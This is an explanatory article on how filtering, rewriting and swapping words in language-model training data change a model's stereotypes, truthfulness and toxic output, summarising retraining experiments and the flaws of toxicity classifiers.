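# How filtering and rewriting training data changes a language model's bias, truthfulness and behaviour

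## What is done to training data, and what is meant by bias and truthfulness?

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. It learns to do this from a corpus, the body of text it is trained on, most of which usually comes from the public web. The web contains insults, stereotypes, partisan argument and factual errors as well as encyclopaedias and textbooks, and a model can reproduce any of them. Developers therefore alter the corpus before training. They remove documents (filtering), have another language model write new versions of them (rewriting), or increase the share of the text they want more of (upsampling). Experiments can partly settle whether these changes make the model less biased or more truthful, but the answer also depends on what "biased" and "truthful" mean, which is disputed.

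### How a model learns from text

A language model is trained to predict tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position in a training text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training program then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next. The penalty is near zero when that probability is close to one, and it grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero. The program then adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its predictions, to make the penalty a little smaller. Because the penalty depends only on which token came next in the document, a false sentence trains the model in exactly the same way as a true one.

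Developers train language models in stages. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the data for every stage of one family of models in *Olmo 3*. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, about three quarters of them from web pages. Midtraining followed, with 100 billion tokens of more carefully selected material, much of it synthetic mathematics, code and question-and-answer text. A short stage on long documents then completed the base model, which continues a text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training turned it into an assistant, first with example conversations, then with pairs of better and worse answers, and then with rewards for good answers. "Midtraining" has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training that mixes specialised data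 with general text.

The penalty depends only on what comes next in the text, so how often a claim appears in the data strongly affects what the model learns. Suppose documents complete the phrase "The bridge opened in" with 1932 in a share *q* of cases and with 1923 in the rest. If the model gives probability *p* to 1932, its average penalty is −*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*), which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. If seven documents in ten have the wrong date, training pushes the model towards a 70% probability of the wrong date. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) points out that models favour accounts that are prominent in their data, and that a correct account may be rare because people passed it on orally or a censor suppressed it.

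*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that, from early in pretraining onwards, how often a fact appears in the corpus strongly predicts whether the model recalls it. *LMEnt* (2025) found the same tendency but concluded that frequency alone does not determine which facts a model learns and forgets. Writing style also affects what models learn. *Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) found that models given conflicting claims more readily learned those in formal, well-spelled text, apparently because text with these features tends to agree with the majority of the data.

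To test whether training favours the truth beyond how often it appears in the data, Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only matched frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. When the errors were random, the correct solution got 59.0% in a model of 86 million parameters. When all the errors followed one consistent false rule, it got 48.8%, which is effectively no preference. When the consistent falsehood made up 60% of the data, models favoured it in 72% of comparisons, and at 80% of the data they favoured it in 90%. The experiments used synthetic problems and models far below commercial size, and models did favour the truth over one false rule that was constructed differently.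 Still, the result suggests that scattered mistakes partly cancel out, while a mistake shared by many documents does not.

### From web crawl to corpus

A filtering pipeline starts with a crawl, a bulk download of web pages. Ettinger and colleagues began with 104 releases of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and extracted the text from 252.6 billion documents. They discarded pages from listed spam and adult sites, pages of extreme length, and pages full of symbols or repetition. They then applied language detection, in which a small classifier guesses the language of each page and the developer keeps pages that score above a cutoff. (For English, *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) sets this cutoff at 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1.) These steps left Ettinger and colleagues with 38.8 billion documents.

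Deduplication then cut the number to 9.7 billion. Ettinger and colleagues removed exact copies, then near-copies that differed only in something like a header, and finally long passages that recurred across pages. This changes what the model learns because it changes how often a claim appears. An article copied by a thousand sites is reduced to about one copy, but a claim that a thousand people have put in their own words still appears a thousand times.

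The steps aimed at content usually combine a blocklist with a classifier. A blocklist is a list of words that cause a pipeline to remove a document or check it further. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to keep knowledge relevant to biological weapons out of a model, so they used a language model to build a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms from scientific papers. About 92% of pretraining documents contained too few of these terms to need further checks. The rest could go to a classifier, a smaller model trained on nearly 200,000 labelled documents, which scores each text between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to contain the unwanted knowledge. The developer chooses a threshold, and the pipeline removes documents that score above it. The pipeline removed 4.96% of the midtraining documents with a threshold of 0.0105, and 2.02% with a threshold of 0.5.

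A quality filter keeps text that resembles a chosen sample of good writing. Ettinger and colleagues used explanatory answers and chatbot conversations as their sample. A toxicity filter flags language so rude or unreasonable that it would drive people out of a discussion. The order of the steps varies, but *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual sequence as quality filtering, then deduplication, then toxicity filtering. Some developers already score documents for truth. The pipeline in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) rates every web document for factual accuracy, grammar, depth and safety, and keeps only those with high combined scores.

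### What a threshold trades away

A classifier makes two kinds of mistake, and a developer who moves the threshold exchanges one for the other. Two rates describe them:

- Recall is the share of all unwanted documents that the filter removes.
- The false positive rate is the share of all harmless documents that the filter removes by mistake.

Many papers give precision in place of the false positive rate. Precision is the share of the removed documents that really were unwanted.

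Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tested one classifier at several thresholds on medical text, which served as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. At a high threshold, it caught 51% of medical documents with a precision of 0.94. At a middle threshold, it caught 85% with a precision of roughly 0.72, calculated from their other numbers. At a low threshold, it caught 99%, but precision fell to 0.45. The table applies these results to a hypothetical corpus of 100,000 documents, 9,000 of them medical, which is about the proportion their figures imply.

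| Threshold | Medical documents removed | Medical documents missed | Other documents removed by mistake | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 4,590 | 4,410 | about 290 | 51% | 0.3% |
| Middle | 7,650 | 1,350 | about 3,000 | 85% | 3.3% |
| Low | 8,910 | 90 | about 10,900 | 99% | 12% |

Between the middle row and the bottom one, the filter catches 1,260 more medical documents but also removes nearly 8,000 more non-medical ones. Glarou and Jaggi accepted that loss because a model's ignorance of a subject declines quickly if even a few relevant documents remain in the training data. O'Brien and colleagues also preferred to remove too much. Their blocklist on its own had 98% recall and 44% to 58% precision, depending on the test set.

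A filter designed for high recall can also remove unrelated text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a blocklist for text about hostile AI, with entries such as "Superintelligence" and "The Terminator". The list was meant to catch all 230 labelled examples while removing less than 10% of the training data, but it caught mainly writing about science, software, ecology and the military. Even when a filter correctly flags a document, removing the whole document can discard text on other topics. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), a classifier marked 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in them were medical. Mistaken removals also affect some groups of writers more than others.

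### Rewriting, upsampling and swapping

A web page might contain the sentence "The nurse said she would ask the doctor whether he had signed the form." A filter can only keep or delete the whole page, while the other methods keep some version of the text.

Rewriting might turn the sentence into "The nurse offered to ask the doctor about the signature on the form." This removes the pronouns, but also the doubt about whether there was a signature at all. A rewriting model can change anything in a text, including things nobody asked it to change.

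Upsampling repeats some sentences in the training data, without rewording them, so that they make up a larger share of it. If nine sentences about doctors use "he" for every one that uses "she", a developer can include the "she" sentence nine times to make the two pronouns equally common. In practice, developers mostly upsample for quality or subject. Ettinger and colleagues give an example in which they drop the lowest-scoring 40% of pages on a topic and repeat the top 5% seven times. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes increasing the share of science and reducing the share of advertisements, sports pages and job postings.

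A counterfactual swap changes only the words that mark a person's group. For example, "The nurse said she would ask the doctor whether he had signed the form" becomes "The nurse said he would ask the doctor whether she had signed the form." If the developer keeps both versions, each job appears equally often with each pronoun. The swap is safe here because the sentence isn't about a particular nurse or doctor, but swapping the pronouns in a biography of Marie Curie would make the text false.

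### Four things that people call bias

*AMBEDKAR* (2025) defines bias in a language model as a systematic deviation of its outputs from a reference, namely the responses that would be intended, justified or fair. The definition is useful mainly because it includes a reference, since much confusion about "bias" comes from people who have different references in mind and don't state them.

Skew in representation is an imbalance in who appears in the text. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, matched names in samples of Common Crawl against a database of people and found about 128,000 per sample. Two thirds belonged to Western men, and 4% belonged to women from former colonies or from minorities with roots there.

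Stereotype bias is a difference in a model's output that follows a social stereotype. For example, a model might write "she" for every nurse and "he" for every doctor when the prompt doesn't give their gender. A model can learn this bias even from a corpus that mentions women as often as men.

Political slant is a consistent tendency to support one side on policy questions or to describe it more favourably. In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) measured it with the Wahl-O-Mat, a German questionnaire that compares a voter's opinions with the positions of the parties. The models they tested agreed more with left-leaning parties, and this tendency was strongest in the larger models. Exler and colleagues point out that readers cannot detect a slant by looking up facts, as they can with an invented claim. For example, an article that mentions only one party's scandals may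 contain nothing false.

The last sense of bias is deviation from the truth. Truthfulness is the extent to which a model's statements are true, rather than how well they match its training data. For example, a model that repeats a popular myth matches its training data well but is wrong.

Correcting one kind of bias can introduce another. Suppose that a model makes nearly every chief executive in its stories a man, and that its developer swaps pronouns in the training corpus until the sexes are equally represented. This should weaken the stereotype, but the corpus would then misrepresent the workforce, since women hold 33.0% of chief executive posts in the United States, according to labour statistics cited in *Who Should Be Generated?* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026). Models can also overrepresent women. Zheng and colleagues asked each of six leading models 30 times to invent an American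 chief executive, and between 77% and 100% of the characters were women, depending on the model. That is far above women's share of the job and also above their 49.8% share of the population. The study measured only outputs, so it does not show whether a deliberate correction was the cause.

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) proved in *FACT-OR-FAIR* that part of this conflict is unavoidable. When a model answers questions with two possible answers, such as which sex has the higher employment rate, its accuracy limits how evenly it can spread its answers. On a scale from 0 (always the same answer) to 1 (an equal split), a model with an accuracy of *a* can reach an evenness of at most −*a* log₂ *a* − (1 − *a*) log₂(1 − *a*). This maximum is 0.47 at 90% accuracy and zero at full accuracy. The limit applies only if the same question has to be answered both accurately and evenly. A model could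 in principle report employment statistics accurately and still vary the characters in its stories. Editing the training data is an imprecise way to produce such a model, though, because the same sentences influence both its factual answers and its stories.

### Other reasons for a changed answer

Factors other than the corpus can make a model's answers more or less biased or truthful, so an answer alone doesn't show whether the corpus is at fault or has been cleaned. Ettinger and colleagues made several different models from one base model using only post-training. Developers also give a finished model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that it receives before every conversation. An instruction to avoid gendered pronouns could change the sentence about the nurse without retraining. The user's wording also matters. Exler and colleagues found that the political views in the models'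 answers shifted with the language of the questions.

A prompt can also supply knowledge that a filter removed, and O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained without the filtered biological knowledge could still use it when it was in the prompt. To show that the data caused an effect, researchers need a retraining experiment, in which they train two models on corpora that differ only in a chosen part and compare the outputs.

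## How do researchers show that the data caused a model's stereotypes?

Stereotypes that are common in a corpus also tend to be strong in the models that learn from it. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, measured this link in OLMo 2, the generation before Olmo 3. They used two standard tests of paired sentences, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. In one pair, the first sentence describes Italy as full of lazy people and the second as full of diligent people. The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, adjusted for length, so 50% means no overall preference.

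Yahia and colleagues then counted how often the key words of each sentence, such as "Italy" and "lazy", appeared within 40 words of each other in a sample of the corpus. They compared this with chance by computing log₂ [*P*(*u*, *v*) / (*P*(*u*) *P*(*v*))], where *P*(*u*) and *P*(*v*) are the frequencies of the two words and *P*(*u*, *v*) is the frequency with which they appear together. A value of 1 means that they appear together twice as often as they would by chance. The more strongly the corpus favoured the stereotyped wording, the more strongly the model tended to favour it, even after corrections for word frequency and sentence length. This correlation was absent at the start of training but appeared within the first 2,000 of about 1.9 million steps.

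### Why a correlation is not enough

This pattern fits the idea that models learn stereotypes from words that occur together, but doesn't prove it. Documents that put "nurse" near "she" differ from other documents in many ways. They may also call nurses gentle, or come from novels rather than hospital websites, and a model could learn the same stereotype from any of these features. If so, changing the pronouns would do little to reduce it.

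Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) point out in *Pythia* that two corpora differ in many respects that researchers cannot control for, so comparing models trained on them doesn't show what caused a stereotype. Changing only one filter or source narrows the comparison, but the result can still mislead if it relies on a single run. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 one-billion-parameter models that differed only in their data. A quality filter that kept the top 10% of documents raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.70 percentage points with one corpus and lowered it by 1.85 points with another.

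Chance alone can produce differences of this size. Yahia and colleagues also examined ten models of 410 million parameters that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a model's starting parameters and the order of its data. Their CrowS-Pairs scores ranged from 48.84% to 52.77%. On the 72 pairs about physical appearance, the highest and lowest scores differed by 19.44 points. Larger models may vary less, but a shift of three or four points between two single runs is weak evidence that a filter changed a model's bias.

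### Retraining from a checkpoint

A cleaner comparison starts from a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of a model partway through training. Researchers continue training from it twice, once with the original documents and once with some of them changed. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, turned this idea into a general recipe:

1. Select test items on which the model shows the behaviour in question, such as questions that it answers in line with a stereotype.
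2. Match documents to those items. The researchers search a stretch of training data for documents that might have caused the behaviour, such as those that mention the profession in the question.
3. Change the matching documents and leave the rest alone.
4. Retrain the model on the altered stretch, starting from the checkpoint just before it. The order of the documents and the training settings stay the same.
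5. Compare the new model's answers to the selected items with those of a model that went through the original stretch.

The second step contains the hypothesis. If the researchers choose documents unrelated to the behaviour, changing them should make no difference. If the behaviour changes, the altered feature is one of its causes, though not necessarily the only one. The recipe requires saved checkpoints and the exact training documents in their original order, so outside researchers can use it only on fully open models. Nadkarni and colleagues used the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2.

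### Swapping pronouns to weaken a stereotype

For gender bias, they used WinoBias, which Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*. It tests whether a system can work out which person a pronoun refers to. One pair of sentences consists of "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design" and the same sentence with "he" instead of "she". The correct answer is the same in both, but one version fits the stereotype and the other goes against it, based on whether US labour statistics show that men or women hold most jobs in the profession.

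Nadkarni and colleagues defined bias as accuracy on the sentences that fit the stereotype minus accuracy on those that go against it. Suppose a model answers 100 pairs and gets 80 of the stereotypical versions right and 55 of the others. Its bias is 80 − 55 = 25 percentage points. If a retrained model gets 72 and 64 right, its bias is 8 points. A model that guessed at random would get about 50 right in each group and have almost no bias on this measure, so a smaller gap is an improvement only if the model stays about as accurate overall.

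From 783 sentence pairs, they selected those in which the model got the stereotypical version right and the other version wrong. They then searched a stretch of training data for documents that mentioned the professions in question. If the stereotype was male, they changed every masculine pronoun in those documents to a feminine one, and if it was female, they did the reverse. They did not check whether a pronoun referred to the person with the job. The changes affected a fair number of documents but very little of the text:

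| Model | Stereotype | Selected sentence pairs | Documents changed | Tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | Male | 82 | 12.1% | 0.6% |
| 1 billion parameters | Female | 91 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| 7 billion parameters | Male | 29 | 7.7% | 0.4% |
| 7 billion parameters | Female | 18 | 4.5% | 0.4% |

The researchers retrained the smaller model for 500 steps and the larger one for 150, and ran each version three times. Bias fell in all four cases. The smaller model started out more biased, and its bias fell further. Because the rest of the text and its order were unchanged, the drop is direct evidence that the pronouns in documents about a profession are one cause of the stereotype.

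The experiment doesn't show what a balanced corpus would do, because the swap was one-sided and left no masculine pronouns in matching documents about mostly male professions. For the smaller model, the swap also covered just 500 steps, less than 0.03% of pretraining, and later training data could undo its effect.

### Controls, and what the method found about facts

Nadkarni and colleagues also used the recipe to test whether models learn facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France, because the two names appear in the same documents. They selected facts that a model had just begun to get right and continued to get right. They then replaced the documents containing both names in the stretch of data just before that point with unrelated ones, nearly always of exactly the same length.

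Accuracy on these facts fell, but it remained 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer to that type of question. If the replaced documents had been the only reason the model learned the facts, accuracy should have dropped to the baseline. It fell that far only when the researchers replaced every document that contained either name, which was between 17.3% and 43.7% of the documents, compared with at most 4.7% before. The model may have learned part of each fact from earlier data, or pieced it together from several documents. Moving documents with both names earlier in training helped models learn the facts sooner.

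Nadkarni and colleagues also tested a control group of facts that they had not targeted, to check whether accuracy had fallen because the altered data made the model worse at everything. Accuracy on the control facts barely changed.

They also retrained on the original data several times and found that identical runs gave different results, which they attribute to the way training divides calculations among many processors. In a related experiment with exam questions, the standard deviation across identical runs ranged from 0.8 to 4.9 percentage points, depending on the model and the test. Some effects were far larger. When they replaced the documents whose keywords best matched a set of science questions, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 89.8% to 48.3%.

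Repeating the original run also addresses a problem with how the test items are chosen. Nadkarni and colleagues selected the WinoBias pairs for which the model in one run got the stereotypical version right and the other version wrong, so the bias on those pairs in that run was 100 points by definition. Some of those answers were luck, so the gap would probably shrink in a new run even with unchanged data. Using fresh runs on the original data as the baseline, instead of the selection run, avoids attributing that shrinkage to the pronoun swap.

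### Earlier work on counterfactual swaps

Researchers began swapping gendered words in training data before today's large language models existed. *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (Lu, Mardziel and colleagues, 2018) used the name counterfactual data augmentation for swaps that also keep the original sentence. Crude swaps can produce nonsense, such as a man who has hot flashes because of menopause (*Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI*, 2024). Lu and colleagues avoided some errors by not swapping gendered words that referred to a named person, so Elizabeth remains a queen in an example from *It's All in the Name* (2019). *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology* (Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues, 2019) deals with languages in which other words must agree with a noun's gender. In Spanish, for example, all three words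 must change to turn "el médico cansado" (the tired doctor) into "la médica cansada".

Later experiments applied swaps to pretraining. In 2022, Rebecca Qian and colleagues had a language model rewrite a corpus so that references to gender, race and age changed at random. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) reports that this substantially reduced bias in the resulting model and slightly improved its performance. Biderman and colleagues took four models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters and repeated the last 7% of their training with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. All four gave fewer stereotyped answers on WinoBias, with only a marginal loss in general language prediction. The largest model began to favour answers that contradicted the stereotype, so a one-sided swap can overcorrect.

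Nadkarni and colleagues confirmed the effect in a newer family of models by changing only documents that mentioned the relevant professions. Trhlik and colleagues instead used models small enough to retrain from scratch for every change to the corpus.

### Deleting and rewriting toxic sentences

A BabyLM is a language model trained on about 100 million words, roughly as many as a 13-year-old may have encountered. Trhlik and colleagues used one that resembles BERT, an older kind of language model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. Training theirs takes about 30 hours on one graphics processor, compared with more than 500 for BERT. They measured bias as the average of the CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet scores, and performance as the average score on three tests of grammar and basic world knowledge.

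Their first experiment added a gender-swapped copy of every sentence that contained a gendered word, which enlarged the corpus by about 59%. Bias fell clearly, and although the model learned more slowly at first, it almost caught up with longer training. Because the larger corpus could itself have affected bias, they trained another model on a corpus with the same number of randomly chosen sentences duplicated. That model's performance suffered just as much, but its bias fell only a little. The effect of the swap was consistent across four random seeds.

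They then turned to toxic language. Automatic classifiers had marked 3.39% of the sentences in the corpus as toxic or hateful, and a manual check of 200 found that the vast majority were indeed toxic. Trhlik and colleagues trained a model on each of three altered corpora:

- Deleting the toxic sentences cut stereotype bias clearly and slightly reduced performance.
- Having Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger language model, rewrite them without the toxicity cut bias only a little and slightly improved performance.
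- Deleting the same number of harmless sentences reduced performance as much as deleting the toxic ones, but did not match the fall in bias.

The harmless deletions show that a smaller corpus does not by itself explain the fall in bias, so the results are causal evidence that toxic sentences contribute to stereotypes. Whether a model produces toxic language itself is a separate question. The evidence is weaker than for the gender swap because Trhlik and colleagues do not report repeating these runs with other seeds.

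It is less clear why rewriting achieved so little. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that Llama may have brought its own style and biases into the corpus. Another possible explanation is that the instructions were to remove the toxicity without changing the meaning, so a crude sentence about how badly women drive could become a polite one with the same stereotype. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

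### How far small models are a guide to large ones

Trhlik and colleagues checked whether their small model was a reasonable stand-in for BERT by applying six existing methods of reducing bias to both. The resulting changes in bias and performance had a correlation of 0.981 between the two models. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the statistic weights the two kinds of change to maximise agreement between the models, which makes high values easier to reach with only a few methods. The six methods were also applied after the models had finished their original training, so they don't test what happens when the corpus is changed from the start. The team's repeat of Qian and colleagues' experiment is better support. Random changes to gender and race again lowered bias and slightly raised performance, using about one eight-hundredth of the computation.

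Even a perfect match with BERT would be weak evidence about current chatbots, because BERT learned by filling in hidden words and chatbots learn by predicting the next token. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) compares pairs of models trained on the same data, one with each method. The models that filled in hidden words chose gender-neutral pronouns much more often. Trhlik and colleagues recommend using small models to find promising methods, then testing those methods on larger models.

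For pronoun swaps, researchers have already run that test on next-token models of up to 7 billion parameters, and the effect went in the same direction. The size of the effect is harder to predict. Biderman and colleagues saw a stronger effect in larger models, while Nadkarni and colleagues saw a stronger one in their smaller model, though they retrained that model for more steps. In the work described here, nobody has deleted or rewritten toxic sentences in the training data of a model that large and then run these stereotype tests, so the BabyLM result is best treated as a hypothesis about large models.

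Post-training adds further uncertainty. Yahia and colleagues found that stereotype scores stayed fairly stable through the later stages of training, which suggests that changes to pretraining data could have a lasting effect. But their tests compare the probabilities of ready-made sentences, and a model may behave differently when it writes freely. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) asked Olmo 3 to write stories about people with given jobs, without specifying their gender. Each stage of post-training increased the odds that the character was a woman, and women were eventually overrepresented relative to the US workforce except in heavily male-dominated jobs. Post-training may therefore help explain why the leading models that Zheng and colleagues tested made nearly all their chief executives women, even if their pretraining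 data linked the job more with men.

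## What happens to a model when toxic text is removed?

Toxicity filters are usually meant to stop a model from writing insults and threats, and they do reduce such output. Deleting toxic sentences also made Trhlik and colleagues' small model less stereotyped. Researchers disagree about whether filtering is the best way to reduce toxic output, because a model trained on little abusive text is worse at recognising abuse and may be harder to correct later.

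### How researchers score toxic output

Most of the studies below use Perspective API, a classifier that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017 and that websites used to moderate comments. Its score, from 0 to 1, is the estimated probability that a text is toxic, not a measure of how abusive the text is.

The standard test, RealToxicityPrompts, consists of about 100,000 sentence openings from the web, some toxic and some harmless. A model continues each one 25 times, and the classifier scores the continuations. Researchers usually report two numbers:

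- Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores for each prompt, averaged over all prompts.
- Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores above 0.5.

Both measures describe a model's most toxic outputs. If each of 25 continuations independently had a 5% chance of scoring above 0.5, the toxicity probability, which is the chance that at least one does, would be 1 − 0.95²⁵, or 72%. Cutting the chance for each continuation to 1% would still leave a toxicity probability of 22%.

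### Early filtering experiments

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. They removed documents that scored above a toxicity threshold on Perspective. They tested the models on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage.

| Corpus | Documents kept | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, harmless prompts | LAMBADA accuracy |
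|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 100% | 0.70 | 0.43 | 50.1% |
| Threshold 0.2 | 85% | 0.51 | 0.32 | 48.5% |
| Threshold 0.1 | 57% | 0.48 | 0.26 | 43.9% |
| Threshold 0.05 | 22% | 0.36 | 0.22 | 34.9% |

The mildest filter achieved more than half of the total reduction in toxicity after toxic prompts, with little downside. The model trained with the strictest filter predicted ordinary web text about as well as a model a third of its size trained on unfiltered data. Only 0.6% of C4 documents had a toxicity score of 0.5 or higher, so all three filters removed mostly text that the classifier had rated unlikely to be toxic.

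Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, compared 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters. The more toxic text they removed from the training data, the less toxic text the models wrote, but the worse the models became at identifying it. This happened even though every model received extra training on labelled examples of abuse before being tested on identifying it. The model that identified toxic text best was trained on a corpus with the least toxic 8% removed.

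Both effects may have the same cause. A model trained on few insults gives them a low probability, but it also has few examples from which to learn how an insult differs from blunt criticism or a quotation. Welbl and colleagues also saw signs of this. Their strictest filter raised prediction loss by 34% on the most toxic documents and by 7% on the least toxic ones.

Toxicity filters also lowered the models' scores on unrelated questions, by 2.7% on average at the strictest setting. The loss of data explains at most part of this drop, since removing the least toxic 8% of documents raised the scores by 1.7%.

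Quality filters improved question answering and the recognition of toxicity, but they also made the models write more toxic text. The quality filter gave higher scores to text that resembled Wikipedia, books and selected websites, and books contain a lot of swearing, sex and violence. Longpre and colleagues found that highly toxic documents had higher quality scores than less toxic ones, so discarding low-quality pages can increase the share of toxic text in what remains. This can't be the whole explanation, because removing the *highest*-quality documents also made the models more toxic.

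### Where automatic scores mislead

Welbl and colleagues also had people rate the continuations, and the ratings confirmed that filtering reduced toxicity. However, after strong measures against toxicity, the raters judged most of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be harmless, so once a model writes little abuse, much of its remaining toxicity score is classifier error. Under the strictest filter, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

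*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective API, a tool that scores text for toxicity. The tool scores a text without information about who is speaking to whom, so it can flag a reply that condemns hatred and miss hatred expressed politely. An early version rated "I am a gay man" as toxic. A Hindi insult scored 0.10, while its English equivalent scored 0.97. The tool also processed only the first 501 characters of a text, so it could miss abuse later in the text. It tends to flag African-American English, which affects whose writing a filter removes.

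A toxicity classifier's errors are hard to notice when the same classifier both filters the corpus and grades the model, as in the experiments by Welbl and colleagues and by Longpre and colleagues. Suppose the classifier wrongly labels harmless pages about gay people as toxic, and the filter deletes them. The resulting model mentions gay people less often, so the classifier rates its output as less toxic.

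Perspective's scores also change over time, because Jigsaw retrained it without announcing every update. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored RealToxicityPrompts about two and a half years after its release. The number of prompts scored as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, although the text was the same. When they rescored the output of 37 language models, one moved from 35th place to 23rd. Toxicity figures are therefore comparable within a study but not reliably between studies. Researchers will soon be unable to rescore old results with Perspective, since Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the tool's last day.

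### Adding toxic text on purpose

Most people use models after post-training, so the toxicity of a base model may matter less than how well developers can correct it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, using the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo, the predecessor of OLMo 2. They kept the amount of C4 text constant and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive language. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, so the full corpus grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models with different seeds for each share.

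Li and colleagues' explanation depends on how models represent concepts. At each layer, a model turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, or a point in a space with many dimensions. A concept has a linear representation if it corresponds to a direction in that space, with points further along it expressing the concept more strongly. Models have more concepts than dimensions, so these directions overlap. Li and colleagues measure a concept's overlap, or entanglement, as the largest absolute cosine between its direction and any other concept's. If the entanglement is 0, developers can change the concept without affecting others. If the directions for toxicity and informal speech had a cosine of 0.8, moving a point one unit away from toxicity would also move it 0.8 units away from informality.

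The researchers used a toy model that had to represent 12 patterns in four dimensions. As they added examples of a rare pattern, it became less entangled with the others. They tested OLMo less directly, by training simple classifiers called probes to tell toxic text from harmless text. Each probe used the output of one of the model's 384 attention heads, the components that pass information between words. The probes were about one percentage point more accurate on average when OLMo was trained with 25% 4chan data than with none, and more of them were highly accurate.

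The best heads matter most for inference-time intervention, also called steering. This method picks 30 heads and shifts their output away from the toxic direction each time the model generates a token, without changing the model's parameters. A stronger shift removes more toxicity but also disturbs the rest of the text.

The table compares the clean corpus with the one that included 10% 4chan data. Each cell gives three numbers in order, which are toxicity on ToxiGen prompts, toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts, and the average prediction penalty on ordinary web text. Toxicity runs from 0 to 100, and ToxiGen contains statements about minority groups. Lower is better for all three.

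| Correction | Clean corpus | 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 31.2 / 2.60 | 49.5 / 46.1 / 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 / 31.0 / 2.62 | 29.1 / 24.8 / 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 24.8 / 2.63 | 16.3 / 20.1 / 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 / 20.4 / 2.72 | 8.2 / 14.3 / 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 / 13.3 / 2.88 | 2.6 / 7.1 / 3.23 |
| Training on example conversations | 39.3 / 28.0 / 2.68 | 37.6 / 25.8 / 2.71 |
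| Training on better and worse answers | 38.9 / 29.7 / 2.71 | 27.5 / 13.0 / 2.73 |

The 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model before correction but less toxic after every kind of correction. Steering at a given strength also damaged its general predictions more, so it is fairer to compare the models at similar levels of damage. Medium steering of the 4chan model did about as much damage as strong steering of the clean one (2.85 against 2.88). At those strengths, the 4chan model was far less toxic on ToxiGen but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts. The clearest support for Li and colleagues comes from training on better and worse answers, which left the 4chan model with less than half the clean model's toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts and almost the same damage to general predictions.

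When more than 10% of the training data came from 4chan, toxicity after steering rose again, though it stayed below the clean model's. The best share could differ for another model or corpus. All the added text came from one forum, so the models may partly have learned to recognise 4chan's style, and a broader mixture of abusive text might not help as much.

### Penalising toxic tokens

Developers can rewrite a document's toxic passages instead of deleting the whole document. In *Detoxification for LLM* (2026), this cut the toxicity probability of GPT-2 XL, an older model, from 0.42 to 0.18. *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) keeps the text but trains the model not to predict the tokens that make it toxic.

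They find these tokens with influence functions, which estimate how an output would change if a training example had slightly more weight. The estimate is *g*ᵀ*H*⁻¹*t*, where *g* is the direction the parameters must move to make a toxic sentence more likely, and *t* is the direction the training example pushes them. The matrix *H* corrects for how sharply the training penalty curves in each direction. A large positive value means the example promotes the toxic sentence.

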